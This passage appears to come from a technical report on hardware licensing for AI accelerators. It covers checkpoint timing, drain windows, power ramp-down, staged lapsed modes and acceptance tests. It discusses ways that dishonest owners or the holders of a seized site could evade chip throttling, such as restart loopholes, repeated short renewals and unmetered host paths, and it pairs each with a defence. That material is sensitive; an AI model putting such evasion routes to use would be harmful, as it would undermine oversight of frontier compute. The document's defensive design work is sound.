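14 TB ÷ 1 TB/s = 14 seconds

Storage can be much slower than its specification. Lablup's storage could in principle accept 250 gigabytes per second, but it averaged 40 during saves, mainly because requests from many servers had to queue. At that speed, saving 14 terabytes would take almost six minutes.

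### How often to save

Each save can interrupt training, but a longer gap between saves means more lost work when something fails. Engineers usually balance the two with the Young-Daly formula. Let δ be the time a save takes, T the time between saves and M the average time between failures. Saving uses a share δ ÷ T of the running time. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, so failures waste a share T ÷ 2M. The total is:

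waste = δ ÷ T + T ÷ 2M

As T grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows. The total is lowest when they are equal, which gives:

T = √(2 × δ × M)

Llama 3's largest model provides a well-documented example. Of its 466 interruptions in 54 days, on up to 16,384 accelerators, 419 were unexpected. These came every 3.1 hours on average, or 186 minutes. If a save takes one minute, which is an assumption and not Meta's figure, the best interval is:

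T = √(2 × 1 × 186) ≈ 19 minutes

An unannounced halt would destroy about 9.6 minutes of work on average. Across 16,384 chips, this is roughly 2,600 chip-hours, worth about $5,200 at the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour. *Checkmate* (2025) assumes saves every 30 minutes and estimates a loss of 4,096 chip-hours per failure. Saving a last checkpoint before a planned halt would take only a minute, or 273 chip-hours.

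Planned stops also lost less work than unplanned ones on the Lablup cluster. When operators ended a run themselves, they typically did so soon after a save and lost three to six minutes of work. Unexpected failures came later in the interval between saves and erased two to three hours. The cluster saved every 2.2 hours during most of its training, although the recommended interval under the formula was 45 minutes. Owners who save this rarely would lose the most work if a license lapsed without warning.

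### Failure rates and faster saving since Llama 3

Larger jobs fail more often because they have more parts that can break. Salpekar and colleagues give a failure rate for 100,000 accelerators, and *Leto* (2026), a paper on fast recovery, cites a projection for 131,072. The table compares these with three actual training efforts.

| Job | Accelerators | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
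| Lablup's cluster | 480 | 56 hours |
| Beam pre-training | 6,144 | 4.7 hours |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 100,000 | 18 minutes |
| Projection in *Leto* | 131,072 | 14 minutes |

Multiplying the two columns gives one failure per 27,000 to 51,000 chip-hours, so the failure rate per chip is fairly similar across the cases. At 100,000 chips, saves that take one minute are no longer practical. The formula gives a save every six minutes, and a third of the running time would go to saving and to redoing lost work.

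Developers have responded with asynchronous saving. The chips pause only while they copy their data to the host's memory, and the host writes it to storage while training continues. In a test with a small Llama model, *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) found that this shortened the pause from 28.6 to 8.4 seconds. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) lets the next training step begin even before the copy is complete. Nvidia's *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that asynchronous saving cut total training time by 4% for one model and 9% for a larger one, compared with ordinary saves every half hour.

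The write to storage still takes as long as before, and until it finishes, the newest safe checkpoint is the previous one. This delay matters less in a lapse than in a power failure, because the host is an ordinary computer that needs no license. Once the data is in its memory, the host can finish writing even if every accelerator has halted. Reflection AI similarly built its saving software as a separate service on the host, so that a checkpoint already copied there survives a crash of the training job.

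Just-in-time saving writes a checkpoint only after something has gone wrong. *CRIUgpu* (2025) explains that the weights change only during a short part of each step, and that several groups of chips usually hold identical copies. After a failure, the software can therefore save the state from a surviving copy and repeat at most one step. This works well when one chip's license lapses, but if all the licenses lapse together, it works only if the chips' memory stays readable.

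Meta's method for 98,000 accelerators has the same weakness. A failed group recovers by copying from a healthy one, so the job writes to permanent storage only every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. If all the licenses lapsed together without warning, the job would lose about 17 minutes of work on average, or about 27,000 chip-hours. As software gets better at surviving isolated failures, it may become less prepared for a halt that affects every chip.

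Cloud computing already has routines for saving work before a planned interruption. Providers rent out spare machines cheaply on the condition that they can take them back, usually after a short warning. *FailBench* (2026) lists saving just before a machine is taken back as an established technique. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes WeChat-YATT, a system that attempts an extra checkpoint when online services need the training chips. A license warning could trigger the same software, and it could arrive days earlier than a cloud provider's warning.

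### Designing the drain window

The last checkpoint may still fail, perhaps because the storage system is overloaded or nobody connected the warning to the job software. The drain window gives the owner a second chance to save the job's state. It should let the owner copy data out of the chip's memory but not continue training.

If the chips stop in the middle of a step, their memory still holds the weights from the end of the previous one. The software can discard the unfinished step, which loses about 20 seconds of work in a large run. The exception is a halt during the weight update, which leaves some weights new and others old. The chip could avoid this by finishing any update that has already begun. That takes only simple arithmetic on each weight, so the matrix units can remain off.

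Copying the data is quick. Salpekar and colleagues report that an accelerator takes about 60 milliseconds to fetch a gigabyte from its host's memory. If copying in the other direction is as fast, a full 80-gigabyte H100 can empty its memory in about five seconds. Each server in the Lablup cluster had about 2 terabytes of ordinary memory, more than the combined memory of its eight accelerators, so a one-minute window would be plenty there. If the host has too little memory and the data must go straight to storage, 14 terabytes take 140 seconds at 100 gigabytes per second. A five-minute window would cover this with some margin, but not at the 40 gigabytes per second that Lablup measured.

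The chip also needs a limit on how much data it sends. O'Gara and colleagues list host-link traffic as a quantity that a chip could meter, and the chip could use that meter to allow one full copy of the memory before closing the link. If the lapsed mode caps link speed, the copy has to finish before the cap begins, because a 14-terabyte checkpoint would take 162 days to send at 1 megabyte per second for the whole job.

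Even a badly enforced window would add little computation. If every daily license ended with five extra minutes of full-speed training, the owner would gain:

5 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 0.35%

This would shorten a 289-day training run by one day. The gain would be even smaller during a pause, because the licenses lapse only once.

Restarts are a more serious loophole. If a chip opened a new five-minute window each time it started without a license, an owner who found a way to compute during the window could restart the chip repeatedly. If each restart took ten minutes, the chip would compute a third of the time, a far higher residual rate than any of the targets discussed earlier.

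The designer can close this loophole by counting the saving window as part of the license's allowance. A daily license would then provide 23 hours and 55 minutes of work and five minutes for saving. In both of Petrie's designs, switching the chip off erases the remaining allowance, so a restart could not bring the window back. In the design with thousands of security blocks, every block would need to reserve enough allowance to save the job, since the blocks may run out at different times. Honest owners lose nothing when a restart doesn't restore the window, because a chip that has just restarted has no job in its memory to save.

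The window for saving a checkpoint gives a dishonest owner little help in continuing the run on other hardware, because any competent owner already has earlier checkpoints. The window adds only the work done since the last one, about ten minutes on average in the Llama 3 example. Refusing the window would punish owners who save infrequently and would barely slow a determined evader.

### Moving users to other chips

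A chip that serves users has little to save, because copies of the model exist elsewhere, but its operator has to handle unfinished requests. If the lapsed mode still allows inference at full speed, the operator doesn't need to do anything. In the other modes, the operator has to clear them from the chip before it slows down or stops.

The drain window should not allow matrix arithmetic, because an owner could disguise training as a last batch of requests. Answering a request takes matrix arithmetic, so the operator should finish requests during the warning period, while the license is still valid. Reflection AI retires its clusters of test environments in a similar way. It sends them no new tasks and lets running tasks finish before removing the machines.

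Most chatbot answers finish within about a minute, but an AI agent may work on one task for hours. The operator can move such a task by sending its text to another chip, which processes the text again and continues. This is usually simpler than transferring the key-value cache. In the earlier example of a model with 30 billion weights, an H100 processes 2,000 tokens in 0.12 seconds, so 100,000 tokens might take six seconds or somewhat more. The operator must also save the files and records the agent was using, or the agent might repeat an action such as sending an email.

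Not all software can resume partway through a task. When a chip fails during Reflection AI's reinforcement learning, the software restarts the interrupted attempts from the original prompt. Reflection AI protects some finished attempts by copying them to the training machines early. In one failure that took down several racks, the run lost about 7% of the groups of attempts in a batch, which the company considered acceptable. Losing work would probably not be acceptable to a customer who had waited two hours for an answer.

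Users can move to other chips only if those chips have spare capacity. Suppose an operator has ten equal groups of chips, each running at 80% of capacity. If one group's licenses lapse, the other nine can take over its work and run at 89%. If all ten groups' licenses lapse on the same night, the operator has no licensed chips left to take the work. Staggered expiry dates are therefore better for inference, whereas an ordinary training job needs its chips' licenses to expire together. An owner who does both could align the dates within each training job and spread the rest over the week.

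Critical services need a longer warning. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent messages may need days to arrange extra staff or test another provider's model. The hospital is a customer of the chips' operator and doesn't see the chips' warnings, so the operator has to pass them on. The operator could also keep a list of such customers and move their jobs first, to the chips whose licenses last longest.

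### Ramping the power down

When a large job stops, the data center's power draw falls almost at once. The Llama 3 report lists the shutdown of an entire training job among the events that changed power use by tens of megawatts and stretched the limits of the grid. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates a drop of 66.7 megawatts when 100,000 H100s go from full power to idle. With servers, network equipment and cooling included, the drop would be 140 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

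Little in the equipment slows the fall in power demand. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that ordinary power supplies stretch such a change to only about 50 milliseconds. Power stations can't adjust nearly that fast, and Nvidia says this leaves them with excess energy and "no outlet". *EasyRider* (2026) warns that losing the demand of a multi-gigawatt data center is enough on its own to destabilize a grid.

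Grid operators have already had trouble with data centers in normal operation. The utility Dominion traced a roughly two-hour oscillation to an area with many data centers, and the owner of one confirmed that its backup power equipment was the cause. An official at Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas, compared AI data centers to steel mills with "very fast, very large ramps", according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026). The equipment maker Siemens Energy warns in its slides *Impact of the AI datacenter on the nearby generation plant* (2025) that the load swings of AI training could damage nearby generators and turbines if nobody smooths them. These cases mostly involve repeated swings, which can build on one another, whereas a lapse would cause a single, possibly much larger drop.

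Some utilities limit how fast a site may reduce its power demand. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), written by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains that these limits are usually set in megawatts per second. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) adds that some areas may refuse new data centers unless the operators accept strict limits. If a late license made all of an owner's chips halt at once, the owner could therefore break a utility's rules.

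Staggering the chips' halts by a few seconds or minutes doesn't prevent a sudden drop in power use, because the first chip to stop also stops the rest of a synchronous job. The chips have to keep drawing power after the useful work ends. Nvidia's GB200 accelerators can already do this. Choukse and colleagues describe settings for the minimum power level, how long an idle chip stays at that level, and how quickly its power then falls. In one test, they held a chip at 65% of its rated power after its work stopped, then lowered the power gradually.

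A lapsing chip could use the same feature during and after its drain window. Ramping a 140-megawatt load steadily down to zero over five minutes lowers it by 28 megawatts a minute and uses about 5.8 megawatt-hours, which cost $350 at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the local utility requires a slower ramp, the chips can keep drawing power after the drain window closes, since the owner gets no computation out of it. The GB200's minimum power draw can be set to at most 90% of rated power, so a small immediate drop remains.

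The firmware must control this wasted work. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a different method, in which the operator's software runs meaningless calculations to keep the chips busy. That is fine for a licensed cluster, but if a chip with a lapsed license could run these calculations for its owner, it could also run useful ones. Batteries are another possibility. Choukse and colleagues recommend them for the constant small power swings of training, but doubt that enough capacity for complete shutdowns, which are rare, is worth the money.

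A national pause could stop many sites on the same grid. *From Barrier to Bridge* puts the largest AI training campuses at up to 10 gigawatts, with 2-gigawatt facilities already partly in operation. Even if each site follows its own ramp, the combined drop in power demand may be too fast, so the authority should stagger the sites' expiry dates and give grid operators the schedule.

### Renewal and restart

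A new license lets the chips work again, but the job takes much longer to recover. Beam's training restarted 103 times in 21.9 days. The median time until the first new training step was 9.7 minutes, and the chips took another 50 minutes to return to 95% of their usual speed. Reflection AI estimated that a restart typically loses about an hour. On Lablup's cluster, loading the checkpoint and training data alone took 33 minutes on average. Salpekar and colleagues took up to ten minutes to restart 98,000 accelerators in the ordinary way, including more than three minutes to reconnect them.

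An owner can therefore lose more than an hour of normal training when a renewal arrives ten minutes late, even if the last checkpoint is perfect. On 16,384 chips, that loss is several times the 2,600 chip-hours that the checkpoint saves. The owner gains more from loading the next license early than from any improvement in how the chips save their state.

Before restarting a job, the job software should check that every chip has a valid license. Lablup's cluster automatically retried failed jobs about every 11 minutes, but only a third of the retry sequences succeeded, partly because retrying doesn't fix a persistent fault. Retrying wouldn't fix a missing license either. If a few chips are still waiting for licenses, the owner can use licensed spares or resume with fewer chips, which WeChat-YATT's checkpoints allow.

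Power has to rise gradually too. Nvidia says that power plants can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden increase in demand. If a pause ended everywhere at once, all the owners would want to restart immediately, so the authority might have to stagger the renewals as carefully as it staggered the lapses.

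## Choosing, staging and testing the lapsed behaviour

No lapsed mode meets all three goals of stopping frontier training, leaving services running and being ready to build, so a designer has to decide which to give up. The table compares six modes. The link limit allows 1 megabyte per second out of each pod of 128 H100s, and the effect on pre-training is for a model with a trillion weights. The figures for reinforcement learning assume producing attempts normally takes 80% of the time. The readiness ratings are Ansari's, from April 2026.

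| Lapsed mode | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Inference | Must the chip recognize workloads? | Readiness | Harm from a mistaken lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt | Stops | Stops | Stops | No | Near-term in firmware; requires R&D in circuits | Severe |
| All work slowed to 1% | 100 times slower | 100 times slower | 100 times slower | No | Requires R&D | Severe |
| Matrix arithmetic cut to 10% | 10 times slower | About 3 times slower | Slow prompts; busy chips lose up to 90% of output | No | Requires R&D | Moderate |
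| Links cut outside the pod | 3 to 50 times slower, more with many pods | Little slower if new weights can enter | Normal for models that fit in a pod | No | Speculative in the chip; near-term in outside equipment | Low for services, severe for large training jobs |
| Approved inference programs only | Stops | Attempts only, with old weights | Normal if approved beforehand | No, but approvers must check programs | Requires R&D | Low for approved services, severe for other work |
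| Throttle when the chip detects training | Slower if detected | Attempts unaffected | Normal apart from false alarms | Yes | Deployable with cooperative owners; near-term against evasion | Moderate |

Two of the ratings need careful reading. The rating for approved programs is the one Ansari gave flexHEG, the guarantee-processor design. The rating for detecting training is for monitoring by cloud providers, which is easier than having a chip act on its own readings.

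Link limits could also harm scientific simulations that run on many chips. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of a limit that would stop frontier training without harming these simulations.

### Matching modes to purposes

A full halt is the best response to theft, because it leaves the thief nothing to sell but parts. Thieves have to unplug chips to take them, and in Petrie's 2025 design a chip's allowance is zero at power-on. A designer could therefore halt a lapsed chip only if it restarts without a license, and let it enter a gentler mode while it keeps running.

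The same rule works against many diverted chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest licensing for chips exported to countries with a high risk of theft or re-export. A chip smuggled before it is licensed never starts working. But a chip that a lawful buyer installs and then rents to a barred customer doesn't restart, so a lapsed license should halt it within days. Cutting only its arithmetic speed would leave it too valuable, as the large Chinese orders for the H20 showed.

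For a pause, the best choice today is a link limit combined with an arithmetic limit. A full halt would stop more training, but it would also shut down public services. Allowing only approved programs to run would be better still, once the hardware for it exists. Governments that allow inspectors in have a simpler option for chips that nobody needs. Scher and Thiergart note that an operator can unplug particular AI chips and let inspectors confirm it with cameras, whereas cutting power to a whole data center could harm unrelated computing.

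The mildest restriction is best for a mistaken lapse, and for most owners that is the link limit alone. It stops large training jobs, but they can resume from a checkpoint, and customers may notice nothing.

These recommendations conflict only if every chip has to follow the same rule. The authority could instead write the lapsed mode into each license, under the same signature that protects the allowance. A license for a company that serves hospitals might allow a month of inference after the lapse, and one for a chip in a known smuggling hub might allow none.

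### Nvidia's staged licensing

Nvidia's virtual GPU software already treats two kinds of unlicensed machine differently. A virtual machine that starts without a license runs at full speed for only 20 minutes. One that had a license but lost contact with the license server keeps running at full speed for seven days by default, according to Nvidia's current documentation for computing work. Customers who run their own license server can change the seven-day period.

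The graphics version adds a middle stage. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for version 16, it limits an unlicensed machine to 15 frames per second after 20 minutes. After 24 hours, the limit drops to 3 frames per second and general computing stops.

Giving recently licensed machines a longer grace period is sensible for billing, because a machine that never had a license may belong to someone who hasn't paid, while one licensed yesterday probably has a network fault. But a seized data center was also licensed yesterday, so its new holder would get the longer period too.

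### A 20,000-chip data center

Suppose a company uses half of its 20,000 H100s to train a model and half to serve customers. At the speed and utilization assumed earlier, all 20,000 chips together perform 8×10^18 operations per second. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated that GPT-4's training took about 2.15×10^25 operations, on roughly 20,000 older A100s over 90 to 100 days. The company's full set of H100s could repeat that run in 31 days, but a run of 10^27 operations would take four years.

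When the licenses lapse, the chips go through three stages:

| Stage | Starts | What the chips can still do | Most training possible in one joint run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links cut | At the lapse | Work at full speed in pods of 128, with 1 MB/s out of each pod | 6.6×10^23 operations in 7 days |
| Arithmetic throttled | Day 7 | The same, with 10% of their arithmetic | 5.9×10^23 operations in 23 days |
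| Halt | Day 30 | Accept a new license | None |

The link limit comes first because it stops large training jobs and spares most services. The arithmetic limit then slows smaller jobs that fit inside a pod. Finally, the halt removes whatever value the chips have left.

The last column assumes the hypothetical training method described earlier, with very rare exchanges and very strong compression. The capped links slow that method by a factor of 2.7. Splitting the work among 156 pods happens to cost another factor of 2.7, if the penalty grows as assumed in the earlier estimate for 780 pods. The total is 7.3, so in the first week the site can complete:

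8×10^18 × 604,800 seconds ÷ 7.3 ≈ 6.6×10^23 operations

In the second stage, the chips are slow enough that the links add no delay, so the slowdown is 10 × 2.7, or 27.

#### After a clerical error

Suppose a clerk puts another site's device IDs on the company's new licenses, and every chip rejects them. The training job saves a checkpoint in the drain window and stops. Customers notice nothing if their model fits in a pod and the operator has prepared its software for the slower links. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving the 10,000 training chips idle wastes $480,000 of computing time a day. A full halt would waste twice as much and cut off every customer.

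Most such errors should take hours or days to correct. If this one takes more than a week, perhaps because the authority's own systems are down, the arithmetic limit begins. Users of lightly loaded chips still get fast answers, although long prompts take ten times as long to process. Chips that serve hundreds of requests at once lose about nine-tenths of their output. The company could raise its capacity for this traffic to about a fifth of normal by moving its idle training chips to serving customers. The authority has 30 days to correct the error before everyone loses service.

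Because unlicensed chips halt on restart, a power cut would take the whole site out of service, and individual failures would gradually take out part of it. At the failure rates of the large training jobs described earlier, 20,000 chips would have about 66 to 124 failures in a week. If each one forced an eight-chip server to restart, 3% to 5% of the site would be out of service by day 7.

#### After a seizure

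Suppose an armed group or a hostile government takes over the same building while the chips are running. The chips keep running at first because their licenses are still valid. If the company has just loaded Petrie's example license, the chips can run for another 7.7 days and perform 5.3×10^24 operations, a quarter of the number used to train GPT-4.

That is more than four times as much training as the staged sequence allows. The two stages together permit at most about 1.25×10^24 operations in a joint run, or 6% of GPT-4's training compute. With Covenant-72B's settings, the figure would be about 1.7×10^23, less than 1%.

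Every unused license stored at the site adds another 5.3×10^24 operations. Documentation from VMware, a maker of data center software, describes a version of Nvidia's license server that runs on the customer's premises, isolated from Nvidia. Staff download licenses and load them by hand. This suits a site without internet access, but whoever seizes the building also gets the licenses on the server. Keeping that stock small does more to limit training after a seizure than making the stages harsher. But it also leaves the site less protected against network failures, which are the reason Petrie recommends licenses that last for days.

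Inference is the greater danger. For a week, the new holder can run every model stored at the site at full speed. If one of them is good at cyberattacks, a week may be far too long, so the site's licenses should specify an immediate halt. For a holder who only wants money, the two stages are worth at most $29 million in computing time, about 3% of what the site would cost at New Carlisle's price per chip.

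Staging also gives the holder a month with chips that still accept programs. An attacker can probe such a chip in many more ways than a halted chip, which accepts only licenses.

### Telling an error from a seizure

A chip has almost no way to distinguish these two cases, because in both its allowance has run out and no valid license has arrived. A location check wouldn't help, because a seized data center hasn't moved. A lost network connection could mean a damaged cable or a holder who has isolated the site. Signs of tampering are better evidence, but the holder can use the chips throughout the first two stages without tampering.

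Behavior that looks suspicious can have an innocent cause. Nvidia (2026) warns that a machine may fail to get a license because someone forgot to adjust its clock, or the server's, for daylight saving time. The refusal is a deliberate safeguard against clocks that have gone backward. Nvidia's *Licenses remain checked out when VMs are forcibly powered off* explains that virtual machines that lose power without shutting down properly keep their licenses reserved for seven days, which can leave none for other users.

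The authority can investigate in ways that a chip can't, such as by telephoning the company, sending an inspector or asking the local police. But what it learns can only help it relax the restrictions, because a hostile holder can block any order to halt, as Petrie and colleagues note. A company that is waiting for an emergency license will make sure it gets through. The restrictions therefore have to tighten in stages by default, and the authority can pause or reverse the stages by issuing a license.

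After the clerical error, the authority could send three-day emergency licenses while the clerk corrects the full set. Staff at a seized site might request emergency licenses under threat, so the authority should first confirm who controls the building, using a channel the site doesn't control.

A dishonest owner could also go through the stages repeatedly. If every short renewal started a new month of restricted use, a few one-day licenses a year would keep the chips running almost all the time. To prevent this, each license could contain separate allowances for normal, pod-only and throttled work, so that the holder never gets more of any of them than the authority signed for.

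### The acceptance test

Before relying on a lapsed mode, the authority should test it on ordinary production chips. The tester should let a small allowance run out, because a special test command might use a different part of the firmware. After recording the chips' normal performance, the tester would take these steps:

1. Measure arithmetic, memory and link speed in each stage.
2. Train a reference model with the best low-communication method available.
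3. Measure inference and some work unrelated to AI.
4. Restart the chips without a license and repeat the measurements.
5. Load valid licenses and check that every chip returns to full speed.
6. Compare calculations from before, during and after the lapse.

In the first step, the tester compares each result with an absolute limit. For the second stage of the example, an H100 should perform at most 99 trillion operations per second across all number formats and arithmetic units, with its memory still at full speed. A pod of 128 may send up to 1 megabyte per second, or about 8 kilobytes per second per chip. The tester should measure this traffic where it arrives, because the chip's own counter would miss any path that the designer overlooked. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ask operators to attest that their monitoring covers every link between servers. An acceptance test should check that coverage independently.

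The tester also has to try every setting and combination. In simulations by Ma and colleagues, removing more of one part of the cache sometimes slowed prefill less than removing a little. Two restrictions together usually slowed the chip by less than the product of their separate effects, but a smaller cache combined with slower memory slowed prefill by more than the product. Multiplying the effects of single restrictions could therefore overestimate or underestimate the combined slowdown.

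Training the reference model is the expensive part of the test. If the target is a hundredfold slowdown, a run that takes one hour with valid licenses should take at least 100 hours without them. On 36 pods of 128 H100s, 100 hours would cost about $920,000. The training team should be free to choose its method and should train models of several sizes. The authority should repeat the test every year or so, because low-communication training methods keep improving.

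Inference tests should vary the length of the prompts and the number of requests served at once, from one to several hundred. Ma and colleagues found that the most effective cache restriction changes at roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens processed together. Most of their memory restrictions hardly affected six programs unrelated to language models, but switching off cores slowed nearly all of these programs. A designer who wants to protect scientific users from a mistaken lapse should therefore avoid switching off cores.

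The restart test should cover power cuts, ordinary reboots, reinstalled drivers and a move to another host computer. In the example, the chips should halt in every case. Nvidia's software gives each newly started machine 20 minutes at full speed, which is reasonable for a commercial product but would be a loophole here.

Renewal has to work almost every time, because one chip that doesn't recover can hold up a whole training job. If a tester sees no failures in n attempts, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3 ÷ n. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, the tester needs 300,000 successful renewals in a row, or 15 on each of the site's 20,000 chips.

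### Signs of failure

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Unthrottled path through the host | Other servers receive more data than the cap allows, or the reference model trains faster than the measured link speed should permit |
| Restriction lost on restart | The chip runs at normal speed after a reboot, perhaps only for a few minutes |
| Silent errors | The same exact calculation gives different answers before, during and after the lapse |
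| Chip that does not recover | One chip stays slow or refuses work after renewal, and the others in its job wait for it |

Silent errors are the easiest to miss, because the chip appears to work normally. Whole-number matrix multiplications are a good test for them, since each has only one correct answer, but results with decimal fractions can differ slightly just because the chip added the numbers in a different order.

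The tester should measure speed rather than rely on a status page, which can be wrong. In one known fault in Nvidia's software, a control panel shows a licensed system as unlicensed because the panel's data is out of date, while Nvidia's command-line tool gives the correct status. Nvidia's *Luxmark causes a segmentation fault on an unlicensed Linux client* (2026) describes a graphics benchmark that crashes when it can't use an unlicensed GPU, which an operator could easily mistake for a software bug. After a renewal, some programs have to restart before they can use the restored features, according to Nvidia's guide. If a chip seems not to recover, the tester should restart the program before blaming the hardware.

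Testers can't find a path by measurement if nobody thought to try it. Petrie recommends that auditors inspect the chip's layout to confirm that several security blocks control every path for computation and data. They would also take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorized changes. Ansari argues that such hardware only needs to make tampering evident, as in nuclear inspections, not impossible. That standard works where inspectors can visit, but it is too weak for stolen chips because no inspector will see the evidence.

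### Published and unpublished tests

Researchers have done parts of this test. Ma and colleagues simulated memory and cache restrictions during inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured traffic during training and inference on four accelerators, and Amodo Design's prototype applied a bandwidth cap with real network equipment. Several teams have trained models with little communication, but not on chips with an enforced link limit.

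Nobody appears to have published measurements of an AI accelerator whose own license had lapsed, or of a reference model trained across many pods under an enforced cap. Nor does anyone appear to have published tests of restarts, renewals and computational correctness under a hardware license. O'Gara and colleagues say that researchers still need to study how owners might get around throttling on existing chips. Nvidia documents its stages but doesn't say how fast "an idle level" is.

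Some of the missing tests could start now. A team with several dozen pods could cap the pods' links with ordinary network equipment and train the reference model, without any licensing hardware. The restart and renewal tests would need only a few H100s with experimental firmware, but Nvidia would have to sign that firmware before the chips would accept it.
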